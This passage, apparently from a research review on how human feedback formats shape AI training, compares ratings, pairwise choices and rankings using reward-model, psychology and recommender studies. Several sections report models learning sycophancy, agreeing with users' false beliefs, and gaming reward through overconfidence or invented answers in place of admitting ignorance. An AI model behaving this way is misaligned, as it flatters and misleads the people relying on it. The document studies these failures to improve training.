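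The reward models usually scored the correction higher, but the agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, so a policy trained on these models would still learn to confirm some errors. These percentages may partly reflect tone, because an instruction to support the user can also make an answer warmer or more assertive, and the comparison did not control for length or sentiment.

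The next test applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model. Sycophancy increased with N on prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. This was partly expected, since the same reward model measured the score gaps and selected the answers. But it shows that gaps measured on deliberately agreeable or corrective answers carry over to answers another model writes without being told to agree or correct. A version of that model trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, was also more sycophantic than the version before it.

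### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy, which subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. In the simple case the amount is 0.4, and the sycophancy rate stays at 30%. The correction does not remove the initial sycophancy. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

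Correcting one bias can also increase another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. In some runs they subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to discourage long answers. They ran each setting, including one with no penalty, four times.

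As the penalty increased, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also predicted less well whether it was right, falling from 0.72 to 0.65 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the penalty had worked. In the runs without a penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

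Lamparth and colleagues explain that features such as length and confidence are correlated, and that when length no longer raises the reward, optimization shifts to other features that do. In the flu example, a length penalty lowers the reward for C, the long, hesitant correct answer. The policy could shorten C by cutting either the detail about antivirals or the qualifications. If the reward model also favours confidence, cutting the qualifications both reduces the penalty and raises the score. Because hedges add length, the penalty alone may cause some of the rise in confidence.

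The length penalty did not significantly change how often the model gave in to users, although length and sycophancy can be linked. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement in some settings.

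Tests on a fixed set of answers cannot rule out that correcting one bias will shift another. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by keeping the reward model, the correction and the test answers the same and varying only the base policy. Depending on the base policy, the correction succeeds cleanly, succeeds but shifts another bias, does harm by shifting another bias, or does harm without shifting one. The test scores are identical in all four cases, even if the test includes each answer's true quality. A developer therefore has to examine what the policy writes after optimization and measure biases other than the target. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on bias correction, and none reported all the evidence needed to establish a clean success.

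They also re-examined a published method for removing length bias, using five reward models. With answers to all prompts pooled, the method reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But a policy only chooses between answers to the same prompt, and among those, four of the five reward models ended up favouring shorter answers. In three of these four, the new bias was stronger than the original length bias, whichever direction that had been.

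Lamparth and colleagues' framework covers any reward that is a single number, including one built from rubric scores, so switching from comparisons to ratings would not avoid the problem.

### How much sycophancy comes from preference training

Before training a model on preference labels, developers train it to predict text and then usually fine-tune it on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage in three families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One benchmark measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, another measures how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, and a third scores advice for features such as excessive validation. The table gives the scores before and after preference training.

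| Benchmark | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Siding with the user's opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Sycophantic advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

In every case, the model's score before preference training was already at least 92% of its score afterward. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Counting the decreases as well, the average change was about 0.3 points. By contrast, OLMo 3's score for sycophantic advice rose from 52.9% to 83.9% during supervised fine-tuning. Its tendency to side with the user's opinion rose most, by 11.7 points, during a later reinforcement learning stage with automatically checkable rewards.

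These results are consistent with the theorem, which predicts an increase in sycophancy only if the reward favours agreement, and a decrease if it favours correction. Shapira and colleagues found both kinds of prompt, so the average effect could be close to zero. The theorem also takes the base policy's behaviour as given and doesn't explain its origin. Yang and colleagues challenge the common assumption that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy, and their evidence against it is strong for these three families.

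The percentages understate some of the changes, because a model that already agrees with nearly everyone has little room to agree more. Tülu 3's rise from 84.8% to 92.0% roughly doubles its odds of siding with the user. The same increase in odds would take a model from 30% to 47%. Averages also hide changes. OLMo 3's score of 87.9% combines four measures, one of which is how often it validates people whom Reddit users had judged at fault. That measure rose by 13.6 points during preference training, while the model became 17.2 points less likely to accept those people's framing of the situation.

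Yang and colleagues also identified a direction in each model's internal activations associated with agreeing with the user, and measured how strongly each training text activated it. In all three model families, the answers marked as better in the preference data activated it more than the rejected ones. Texts for supervised fine-tuning activated it about as strongly overall, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many of them. But the measure is crude and probably picks up more than sycophancy, since one of the highest-scoring datasets in OLMo 3 consists of maths problems.

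Experiments on small open models can show that a model may become very sycophantic before preference training, and that preference training need not increase its sycophancy. They are less informative about human feedback, because some of the preference data came from LLM judges, as dataset names in OLMo 3 indicate. Much of the supervised fine-tuning data also came from larger commercial models that had already been through preference training, so the small models may have inherited sycophancy that human judges originally rewarded. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence. A cleaner test would be to fine-tune a model only on answers written by people, then measure its sycophancy before and after training on human preferences.

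## Psychological experiments on rating, choosing and ranking

Psychologists and examiners have compared ratings with choices for about a century, using judgments of aviation cadets, job applicants, school essays and second-hand dictionaries. Some of these experiments change only one feature of the format, whereas studies of AI feedback often change several at once.

### Errors on rating scales

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described what is now called *halo*, in which a rater's general impression of a person influences the scores for qualities that should be judged separately. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early personnel manual, gives his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of different qualities had correlations between 0.51 and 0.64.

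Some of that correlation may be real, since an intelligent cadet may also lead well. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) repeats a warning from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that only an experiment can show that a general impression alters judgments people had enough information to make separately. In Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 experiment, students watched a filmed interview with a college instructor who had a foreign accent and behaved either warmly or coldly. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating.

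Rubrics are vulnerable to this error. Suppose a judge scores an answer on accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone, and a warm manner raises all four scores by half a point. The learner gains two points for one change, though the total appears to reflect four independent pieces of evidence. The layout of the form may also matter. Saal and colleagues mention a 1949 finding that the correlation between two traits seemed to depend on how far apart they were on the page.

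*Leniency* is a tendency to score everything high. Saal and colleagues trace the term to a 1929 article by Kneeland about raters who score "well above the midpoint". They point out that this definition, still the most popular way to measure leniency, assumes that the average employee deserves a middling score. Good hiring and training are meant to make that assumption false, so a high average alone doesn't show whether the rater was generous or the work was good.

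If lenient raters give nearly every answer a 6 or a 7, most of the variation in scores comes from the occasional 2. The reward model then learns mainly what draws a bad mark, and the policy may do better by avoiding offence, for instance by agreeing with the user, than by giving excellent answers.

Some raters also stay near the middle of a scale while others go to its ends. Chen, Lee and Stevenson found in 1995 that Japanese and Chinese students chose the midpoint of rating scales more often than American and Canadian students did, and that the Americans were the most likely to choose the extremes. When a developer pools raw scores, people who use the whole scale have more influence. Suppose a cautious rater gives a correct answer 5 and a flattering one 3, while a bold rater gives the correct answer 1 and the flattering one 7. The flattering answer averages 5 and the correct one 3, so a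 learner scores higher by pleasing the bold rater. The answers would have tied if each rater had chosen between them, or if the developer had normalised each rater's scores.

*Acquiescence* is a tendency to agree with whatever a question states. The survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser (1981) randomly split a sample of Americans in half and gave each half one of two opposite statements. About 60% of one half agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 57% of the other half agreed that social conditions are more to blame. Some people must therefore have been ready to agree with either statement.

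Here the person giving the feedback agrees too easily, whereas in sycophancy the model does. The two can combine. A rubric line such as "the answer corrects the false belief" is a statement, and a judge inclined to say yes needs little reason to agree with it. In the flu example, a policy could earn the tick by remarking in passing that antibiotics "may not suit every infection" and still draft the request for them. Asking whether the answer corrects the belief or leaves it standing avoids this problem because the judge has no statement to agree with.

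### Forced choice and self-flattery

Job applicants often take personality tests, and they have a reason to present themselves well. On an ordinary test, an applicant can strongly agree with "I finish what I start", "I get on with strangers" and "I stay calm under pressure". On a forced-choice test, these three statements appear in one block and the applicant picks the one that describes them best and the one that describes them least, so they can no longer endorse all three equally.

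The protection depends on which statements the test designer puts together in a block. Choosing among three equally flattering statements reveals something about the applicant, but if one is "I finish what I start" and another is "I lose my temper", anyone can see which to pick. Designers therefore measure how desirable each statement sounds and group those with similar scores.

Reviews generally find less faking on well-built forced-choice tests than on ordinary ones, though some remains. Cao and Drasgow (2019), in *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?*, combined studies of forced-choice tests in high-stakes settings and found that applicants inflated their scores more on traits that were highly relevant to the job. This would make sense if applicants for an accounting post, for example, guess that the employer cares more about diligence than sociability, even when the two statements are equally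 desirable in general. Test designers therefore have to match statements on how desirable they seem in the situation where people take the test. Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues (2023) add that researchers still did not fully understand the measurement properties of forced-choice tests, especially in comparison with ordinary ones.

Forced choice makes scores hard to compare between people. Suppose a test awards 2 points to the statement ranked first, 1 to the second and 0 to the third. The table shows two applicants, with their true levels given out of 10.

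| Trait | First applicant's level | Second applicant's level | Points each receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diligence | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Sociability | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Calmness | 7 | 1 | 0 |

An employer would much rather hire the first applicant, but both applicants rank the statements in the same order, so they get the same points. Every applicant's points add up to 3, so anyone who scores high on one trait must score low on another. Psychologists call such scores *ipsative*. Newer statistical models recover some of the missing information from patterns across many blocks of statements. Pairwise feedback has the same limitation across prompts.

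These results support pairwise comparison of AI answers less than they seem to. In a personality test, the person choosing also wants a high score, and the format works by making that person give something up. In AI feedback, the judge chooses but the policy receives the reward, so the judge gives up nothing by picking a flattering answer over a plain one. Matching the options could still carry over. If a developer paired answers of similar warmth and length, neither quality could decide the comparison.

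### Comparing school essays in pairs

British examiners have tested pairwise comparison on long texts. In *comparative judgement*, teachers or examiners read two pieces of work and say which is better overall. A statistical model, usually Bradley-Terry, then turns many such choices into a scale. Alastair Pollitt, who promoted the method, argued that people are poor at giving absolute marks and good at comparing. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (2012), Whitehouse and Pollitt had 23 judges compare 564 essays and reported a reliability of 0.97. Reliability estimates how much of the variation in the final scores reflects real differences between essays, so at 0.97 only about 3% of the variation would be error.

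That estimate was probably much too high, because the method was *adaptive*. After the first few rounds, software paired essays that had similar scores so far, to avoid wasting effort on comparisons with an obvious winner. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, simulated the procedure and found that it could produce a reliability estimate above 0.8 even when the results were random.

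If all the essays are equally good and judges decide by tossing a coin, some essays will still have two wins after two rounds. The software pairs these with each other, so one essay in each pair wins again, this time against an opponent with a high estimated score, and its own score rises further. Unlucky essays likewise lose to opponents with low estimated scores, and their own scores fall further. The software seldom pairs an essay from the top group with one from the bottom group, a comparison that could expose the mistake. The scores spread out, and the formula counts the spread as real variation.

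Adaptive pairing inflates reliability less with real essays, but still substantially. In a trial with 150 essays from an English exam for 16-year-olds, the estimated reliability was 0.97 with adaptive pairing and 0.72 with random pairing. Comparing every essay in a subset with every other lowered the adaptive figure to 0.84. A safer check is to divide the judges into two groups, compute a scale from each group's choices, and see whether the scales agree. Kinnear, Jones and Davies list this split-halves method as one of the two widely used estimates in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*. Developers who select pairs adaptively for AI feedback could also overestimate reliability if they judged it from the fitted scores alone.

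Reliable scales need many comparisons. A meta-analysis of 49 comparative-judgement exercises found that each piece of work had to appear in 10 to 14 comparisons to reach a reliability of 0.70, and in 26 to 37 to reach 0.90, which examiners often want when the stakes are high. Each comparison covers two pieces, so 100 essays would need 500 to 700 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and 1,300 to 1,850 for 0.90.

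In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (Benton and Gallacher, 2018), examiners took an average of 3.5 minutes to compare two of the 150 exam essays, each about 500 words long. At that speed, meeting the higher standard for 100 essays would take between 76 and 108 hours. Marking each essay once would take about 12 hours, based on a rough estimate of 7 minutes per essay that Benton and Gallacher derived from a questionnaire.

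Benton and Gallacher then asked why comparing helps. A comparative exercise differs from ordinary marking in three ways at once: judges see two essays at a time, several judges see each essay, and a statistical model removes differences in leniency. Another 17 examiners had marked the same essays out of 40, so they could build artificial comparisons from the marks. For each pair of essays that a real judge had compared, they looked up which one a single marker had scored higher, and chose at random if the marks were equal. They tested each method by how well its scores correlated with the pupils' coursework in English language and their results in English literature.

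| Method | Judgments per essay | Examiner minutes per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with literature result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 1 | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, adjusted for the marker | 1 | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Two marks | 2 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Two marks, adjusted for the markers | 2 | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Real comparisons, adaptive pairs | 14.4 | 25 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
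| Real comparisons, random pairs | 13.4 | 23 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Comparisons built from marks | 13.4 | 94 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Average of 17 marks | 17 | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Comparisons built from marks did about as well as real ones, so putting two essays side by side did not improve the judgments. Each comparison took half as long as a mark and covered two essays, but the method needed so many comparisons that two adjusted marks gave similar or better results in less time. The adaptive scores, despite their reported reliability of 0.97, predicted the pupils' other results no better than a single adjusted mark. With about 125 pupils, gaps of 0.02 or 0.03 between methods mean little, so the broad pattern is clearer than the order of any two neighbouring rows.

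This seems to conflict with Shah and colleagues, whose crowd workers made fewer errors when comparing than when scoring. Differences between the judges may explain this. Benton and Gallacher's markers were experienced and had a detailed mark scheme, which gives a mark of 25 a fairly stable meaning. Untrained workers have to invent the scale as they go, and seeing a second item gives them a reference point. Shah and colleagues' workers also gained little from comparing on the tasks most like judging an essay. For AI feedback, this suggests the benefit of pairwise comparison depends on how well developers have trained their annotators to use a scale.

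### What examiners let sway them

Benton and Gallacher found no sign that making quick comparisons leads judges to favour longer essays. Very short essays did badly under every method, and very long ones did no better than those of average length. This pattern was about the same for comparisons and marks. All the judges had marking experience, so the result may not extend to hired annotators, and is even less likely to extend to members of the public.

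In *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement*, Chambers and Cunningham (2022) had volunteers copy out 40 scripts from a physical education exam in versions that differed in one respect. None of these changes would have raised a script's mark under the official scheme. Ten experienced examiners ranked scripts in packs of four from best to worst, and no examiner saw both versions of the same script. The table shows the effect of each change on the examiners' rankings, converted to approximate marks out of 60.

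| Change to the script | Effect on its position | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers replaced with blanks | 5.2 marks lower | 0.03 |
| Handwriting made easier to read | 4.7 marks higher | 0.05 |
| Spelling, punctuation and grammar corrected | 1.3 marks higher | 0.44 |
| Crossings-out and insertions tidied | 1.0 mark higher | 0.78 |

Only ten scripts tested each change, so the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects, and the handwriting result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Handwriting is also partly relevant, because a judge cannot credit an illegible answer. The examiners also ranked a script lower when it contained blanks, which is harder to defend because a blank and a wrong answer both earn nothing under the mark scheme. An earlier experiment with chemistry scripts found an effect of about two marks in the same direction, but it was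 not statistically significant.

A pupil who knew this would guess at every question. A model trained on the rankings would likewise learn to make up an answer instead of responding "I don't know". A question-by-question mark scheme prevents this because the judge must decide whether each answer is right before forming a view of the whole. The examiners in this study were instead asked for an overall impression.

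### Choosing the best and the worst

Judges can also use *best-worst scaling*, picking the best and worst items from a small set without ordering the rest. A judge who picks A as best and D as worst from A, B, C and D has settled five of the six pairs, all but B against C. A simple score for each item is the share of its appearances in which judges called it best, minus the share in which they called it worst. An item that appears in eight sets and is called best in six and worst in one scores 6/8 − 1/8, or 0.625.

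Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst scaling with rating scales in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017). They asked crowd workers how positive or negative English words and short phrases were. Some workers gave each term a number, and some picked the most positive and the least positive of four terms. With the same total number of annotations, best-worst choices produced more reliable scores, meaning that scores computed from one half of the annotations agreed better with scores from the other half. Best-worst scaling avoids several of the errors of rating scales because a judge can't rate every term leniently or place every term near the middle.

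Best-worst scaling has its greatest advantage over pairwise comparison when items are short. A judge can take in four phrases at a glance, but four 500-word essays contain 2,000 words. At the reading speed of Benton and Gallacher's examiners, about 300 words a minute, reading them once would take nearly 7 minutes. Reading five separate pairs would take about 17 minutes, so the set of four still saves time per verdict. However, the judge has to remember more, and memory may favour whatever stands out. If every judge picks the most enthusiastic of four answers as best, the results will be consistent but will measure enthusiasm rather than quality.

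### When the question changes the preference

People may choose one option but put a higher price on the other, which economists and psychologists call a *preference reversal*. In the standard experiment, by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971), participants considered pairs of bets with nearly the same average return. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Many participants chose the safe bet but asked for more money to sell the long shot. Of 173 students, 73% priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet.

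Participants saw both bets when choosing but one at a time when pricing, and they also gave a different kind of response in each task. Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic (1988) kept both options in view and varied only the response. One of their problems concerned two road-safety programmes. The first would reduce annual deaths to 500 and cost $55 million, and the second would reduce them to 570 and cost $12 million. When participants chose between them, 67% preferred the programme that saved more lives. Other participants saw the same figures without the cost of the first programme, and filled in the amount that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% named more than $55 million, so nearly everyone else implied that the cheaper programme was better.

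Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, summarises the usual explanations. According to the *compatibility principle*, a feature gets more weight when it is on the same scale as the response, so the $16 prize counts for more when people answer in dollars. According to the *prominence principle*, the feature people consider most important gets more weight when they choose than when they match amounts. For example, most people consider lives more important than money, and that can decide which option they choose.

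Both principles bear on how to record judgments of AI answers. If judges regard accuracy as the most important quality, they may give it more weight when choosing between answers than when scoring them. This would help only when they can tell which answer is accurate. Whitfill and Slocum asked judges how much they would pay for a better answer. The compatibility principle suggests that, because the response is an amount of money, judges may give too much weight to advice with financial consequences. No one appears to have tested this for chatbot answers.

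### Seeing options together

Hsee's own experiments asked for the same kind of response each time and changed what people saw. In the best-known experiment, 116 students imagined they were studying music and wanted to buy a used music dictionary for between $10 and $50. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and said how much they would pay for each. Others saw only one and did not know the other existed.

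The second experiment used two applicants for a programming job. The dollar averages for both experiments were as follows.

| Option | Seen with the other | Seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary A: 10,000 entries, like new | $19 | $24 |
| Dictionary B: 20,000 entries, torn cover | $27 | $20 |
| Applicant A: 10 programs written, grade average 4.9 out of 5 | $31,200 | $32,700 |
| Applicant B: 70 programs written, grade average 3.0 out of 5 | $33,200 | $26,800 |

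Hsee argues that some features are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. So a student who sees only dictionary B judges it by the torn cover, while one who also sees dictionary A can tell that B's 20,000 entries are a lot. Similarly, students judging the applicants had a good idea of what a grade average meant, but little idea of what having written 70 programs in an unfamiliar language meant.

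The reversals were statistically strong in both experiments, but one difference within each could have been chance. These were the $4 advantage of dictionary A when students saw each dictionary alone (p = 0.1) and the $2,000 advantage of applicant B when students saw the applicants together. The data firmly support the conclusion that the hard-to-judge feature gained weight when the options appeared together.

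If this explanation is right, people judging one option should also do better when someone tells them what its numbers mean. Hsee tested this with 202 students and two CD players. Player A had cleaner sound, with 0.003% distortion against 0.01% for player B, but it held 5 discs and player B held 20. Students who saw only one player offered more if it was B, while those who saw both offered more for A. Hsee then told other students that distortion in most players ranged from 0.002% at best to 0.012% at worst. These students offered more for A whether they saw one player or both.

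A judge who sees only one answer can therefore get some of the benefit of side-by-side viewing if the developer describes what good and bad answers look like or supplies the relevant facts. For the flu request, one sentence stating that antibiotics do not act on viruses would give someone judging answer B much of the help they would get from seeing answer A beside it.

Partial guidance can backfire, though. In another experiment, students valued televisions with scores for picture clarity and warranty, knowing at first only that higher was better. Set A had the clearer picture and set B the longer warranty. Hsee then explained that the warranty score was a number of months. With this explanation, students who saw only one set gave the warranty more weight, which produced a reversal where there had been none. The feature that is easiest to understand gains influence, even if it is not the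 most important. A guide that explained politeness in detail but accuracy only briefly might lead judges to reward politeness.

Seeing options side by side does not always bring people closer to the right answer. Hsee and colleagues report a study of a dispute between neighbours. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave both $500. When the two were shown side by side, 75% of participants found the unequal settlement more acceptable. When participants rated the settlements one at a time, 71% gave the equal settlement the higher rating. The comparison made it obvious that $600 is more than $500 and made fairness less decisive. Reasonable people could disagree about which judgment is wiser. Because the form of response also differed between the two conditions, the cause of the reversal is less certain than in the dictionary study.

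A comparison can also make a tiny difference decisive. Hsee and colleagues describe two business school applicants who are identical except that one scored 610 on the admission test and the other 590. When an evaluator sees them together, the applicant with 610 should always win, because nothing else separates them. When they are seen separately, both may seem equally good if the evaluator knows only that the average score is 500, but one may look good and the other bad if the average is 600. The 20-point difference may be far too small to matter for how either would do on the course.

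Hsee and Jiaying Zhang later named this *distinction bias*. In one of their 2004 experiments, people who considered several possible tasks together predicted that reading a list of 25 positive words would make them happier than reading a list of 10. People who actually read one of the lists were about equally happy with either. Comparing the lists side by side had made the number of words seem more important than it was to people who read only one.

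Like the people who read one list, chatbot users usually see only one answer and never learn that another was a little warmer or better formatted. Side-by-side evaluation is most useful when the answers differ in an important way that is hard to judge from one answer alone, such as a factual error or an omission. When the answers are equal in those respects, comparing them draws the judge's attention to whatever differences remain.

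Developers could reduce the problem by letting judges record a tie or a slight preference. They could also collect separate ratings before asking for a comparison, so the data would show which differences appear only when judges see the responses side by side. The dictionary experiment suggests interpreting these differences carefully, because they may be trivial or may be important but impossible to judge from one response at a time.

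### Adding a third option

The other options in a list can also influence a choice. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed in 1982 that adding an option few people want can change how people choose between the other two. Suppose one restaurant has better food and another is closer. A third is further away than the first and has slightly worse food, though still better than the second's. Few people choose the third, but adding it tends to move choices towards the first. This is the *attraction effect*, and the unwanted option is the *decoy*.

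Later experiments suggest that the decoy effect is fragile. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin (2014) produced it when options appeared as a table of numbers, but mostly failed to when people looked at pictures or tasted drinks. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that a decoy works only if people notice that it is inferior and do not already have a firm preference. Both conditions are easier to meet with two columns of figures than with real products. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) found in two of its three studies that a third option also changed the difference between joint and separate evaluation. The dictionary results may therefore differ for longer lists.

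Written answers are more like real products than like tables of numbers, so decoys may have little effect on how people judge them. The most likely exception is a list of answers from one model, because these often include near copies. An equally good copy takes first places away from the original, as the earlier flu example showed. A copy with an obvious extra flaw could instead win the original more first places by making it look good. If B appeared beside an equally confident but badly formatted version of itself, a judge might notice that B is neater and not check whether it is true.

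## Evidence from search engines and recommender systems

Search engines and recommender systems learned from human feedback long before chatbots did. A recommender uses people's past behaviour to predict what a user will like, and a search engine ranks web pages by how well they are likely to answer a query. Developers of both have used star ratings, thumbs up or down, clicks and judgments from paid assessors, and some have changed format when the old one proved noisy or easy to exploit. YouTube once favoured videos with many views, which rewarded misleading titles because a click counted even if the viewer left at once. In 2012 it began to favour videos that people spent more time watching.

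### How consistently people rate the same thing

Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009), in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, asked people to rate the same films in three separate sessions. On a five-star scale, the root-mean-square difference between sessions ranged from 0.56 to 0.82 stars, depending on how the researchers compared them. A difference of 0.56 would result if 31% of the ratings moved by one star and the rest stayed the same.

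This inconsistency limits how accurate any recommender can appear to be. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* measures this limit on a commercial film site. The "magic barrier" is the lowest expected error that any algorithm could achieve when predicting users' ratings. Suppose each rating is a stable opinion plus an independent random error of typical size s. The difference between a user's two ratings of the same film contains two such errors, so its typical size is √2 × s. The range that Amatriain and colleagues measured implies that s is between 0.39 and 0.58 stars.

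For comparison, the system that won Netflix's million-dollar prediction contest in 2009 had an error of about 0.86. The comparison is rough because the contest used other people's ratings, but it suggests that inconsistency could account for between a fifth and just under half of the winner's squared error. People may also remember their earlier ratings, which would make them look more consistent than they are. Inconsistency similarly limits how well a reward model can score when developers test it on held-out human ratings.

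*Implicit feedback*, which developers infer from what people do, is noisy too. *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025), from the music service Deezer, explains that Deezer counts listening to a song as positive and skipping it, usually within 30 seconds, as negative. People replay songs far more than they rewatch films, so Deezer can repeatedly observe how one person responds to the same song without asking them. But a listener who skips a song on the tenth play may dislike it, be tired of it, or want something else that evening.

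### Ratings that drift towards a displayed score

Many sites show users a predicted rating next to the item they are about to rate. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Dan Cosley and colleagues tested how this affects ratings on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. Users re-rated films they had rated before, and some saw predictions that the researchers had deliberately set too high or too low. Their new ratings tended to move towards the prediction, whether or not it was accurate. Users did notice that something was wrong with a system that manipulated its predictions, which was a drawback for the site. Changing the rating scale had little effect, as people rated fairly consistently across scales.

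The films in that experiment were ones people had seen some time ago, so uncertain memories might explain the result. Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues addressed this in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013). In the first two of their three laboratory experiments, participants rated a television programme immediately after watching it, and their ratings still moved towards the prediction they had seen. The ratings moved roughly in proportion to how far the researchers had shifted the prediction. The effect depended on how reliable participants thought the system was, so people seemed to treat the prediction as evidence about the programme and not merely as an arbitrary number.

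This influence makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a viewer would give a film 3 stars on their own, but sees the site's prediction of 4 and gives it 3.4. The measured error is 0.6 stars when it should be 1. If the site trains on the 3.4, its next prediction for similar viewers will also be too high. *Is seeing believing?* points out that manipulators could benefit too, because fake ratings that raise a film's predicted rating may lead honest users to rate it higher.

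In AI feedback, an LLM judge's score could likewise sway annotators who see it before giving their own. Their agreement with the judge would then be poor evidence that either is right. Pairwise comparison is also vulnerable, since a label such as "recommended answer" could sway the choice. Developers can avoid the problem by hiding earlier scores until the annotator has finished.

### Who chooses what to rate

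People mostly choose which films to watch and which of those to rate, so the ratings a site collects aren't a fair sample of opinion. In 2007 Benjamin Marlin and colleagues asked users of Yahoo's music service to rate songs picked at random. Low ratings were much more common for these songs than for songs that users had chosen to rate.

Suppose 100 viewers love a film and 900 are mildly bored by it. If half of those who love it press thumbs up and 2% of those who are bored press thumbs down, the site records 50 thumbs up and 18 thumbs down. The film appears to have 74% approval, although nine in ten viewers were bored. Collecting more ratings in the same way would not correct this error.

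This error depends on who picks the items and the raters. Absolute ratings avoid it when a company pays annotators to score a random sample of answers, but it may still occur when a website lets visitors vote only on the comparisons they care about.

### Netflix replaces stars with thumbs

In April 2017 Netflix replaced its five-star ratings with a thumbs up and a thumbs down. According to Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, many members misunderstood what the stars were for. On shopping and review sites, a star rating contributes to a public average, so people rate to advise others, whereas Netflix used the stars to personalise each member's suggestions. It expected thumbs to make this clearer, and in its tests they produced 200% more ratings activity. The company ran the test on hundreds of thousands of users in 2016, according to Samuelson's *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With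 Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down* (2017).

Todd Yellin, a Netflix vice-president, gave journalists another reason for dropping star ratings. The Fader's *Netflix Has Scrapped Its Star Ratings System* (2017) reports that he saw users give high ratings to prestige documentaries and low ones to popular romantic comedies and action films. Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings In Favor Of Thumbs Up* (2017) adds that he saw a large gap between these ratings and what people watched. A member might sincerely think a documentary deserves five stars and still want to watch an Adam Sandler film. The stars may have measured admiration reliably, but Netflix wanted to predict viewing.

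A thumbs rating carries less detail than a star rating, so Netflix needs more of them to learn as much. If people used all five stars equally often, a star rating would carry about 2.3 bits of information, while a thumbs rating carries at most one bit. Three thumbs ratings could carry slightly more than one rating on the star scale. In practice people use neither scale evenly, and the extra ratings may come from members who already rated most, so the tripling in ratings doesn't show whether Netflix learned more. In 2022 the company restored some of the detail by adding a "two thumbs up" button for favourites.

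Netflix also changed several things at once. It reduced the number of points on the scale, changed what members thought their response was for, and replaced the stars beside each title with a "% Match" score, a prediction of how much that member would enjoy it. The 200% figure shows that people respond more often to the new design as a whole, but it doesn't measure whether their responses are more accurate. Netflix's announcement includes no measure of whether its recommendations improved.

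### Where searchers look and click

A page of search results resembles listwise feedback, because the user sees about ten options and clicks on one or more, or none. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, recorded students' eye movements to find out what these clicks mean. The students used Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. Other people ranked the results by how promising the title and short extract looked, without knowing Google's order.

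Students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked on the first much more. Google's first result is usually better, which could explain the difference, so in a second experiment the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some students. The table combines the swapped and normal pages on which the student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

| Judges' view of the top two results | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
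|---|---|---|
| First is more relevant | 34 | 2 |
| Equally relevant | 20 | 4 |
| Second is more relevant | 15 | 9 |

Students usually clicked the first result even when the judges thought the second was better. If position didn't matter, the last row would be close to the reverse of the first. Only 11 students contributed to these counts, so the exact proportions are uncertain, but the effect is large. Joachims and colleagues attribute it to students' trust in Google's ranking.

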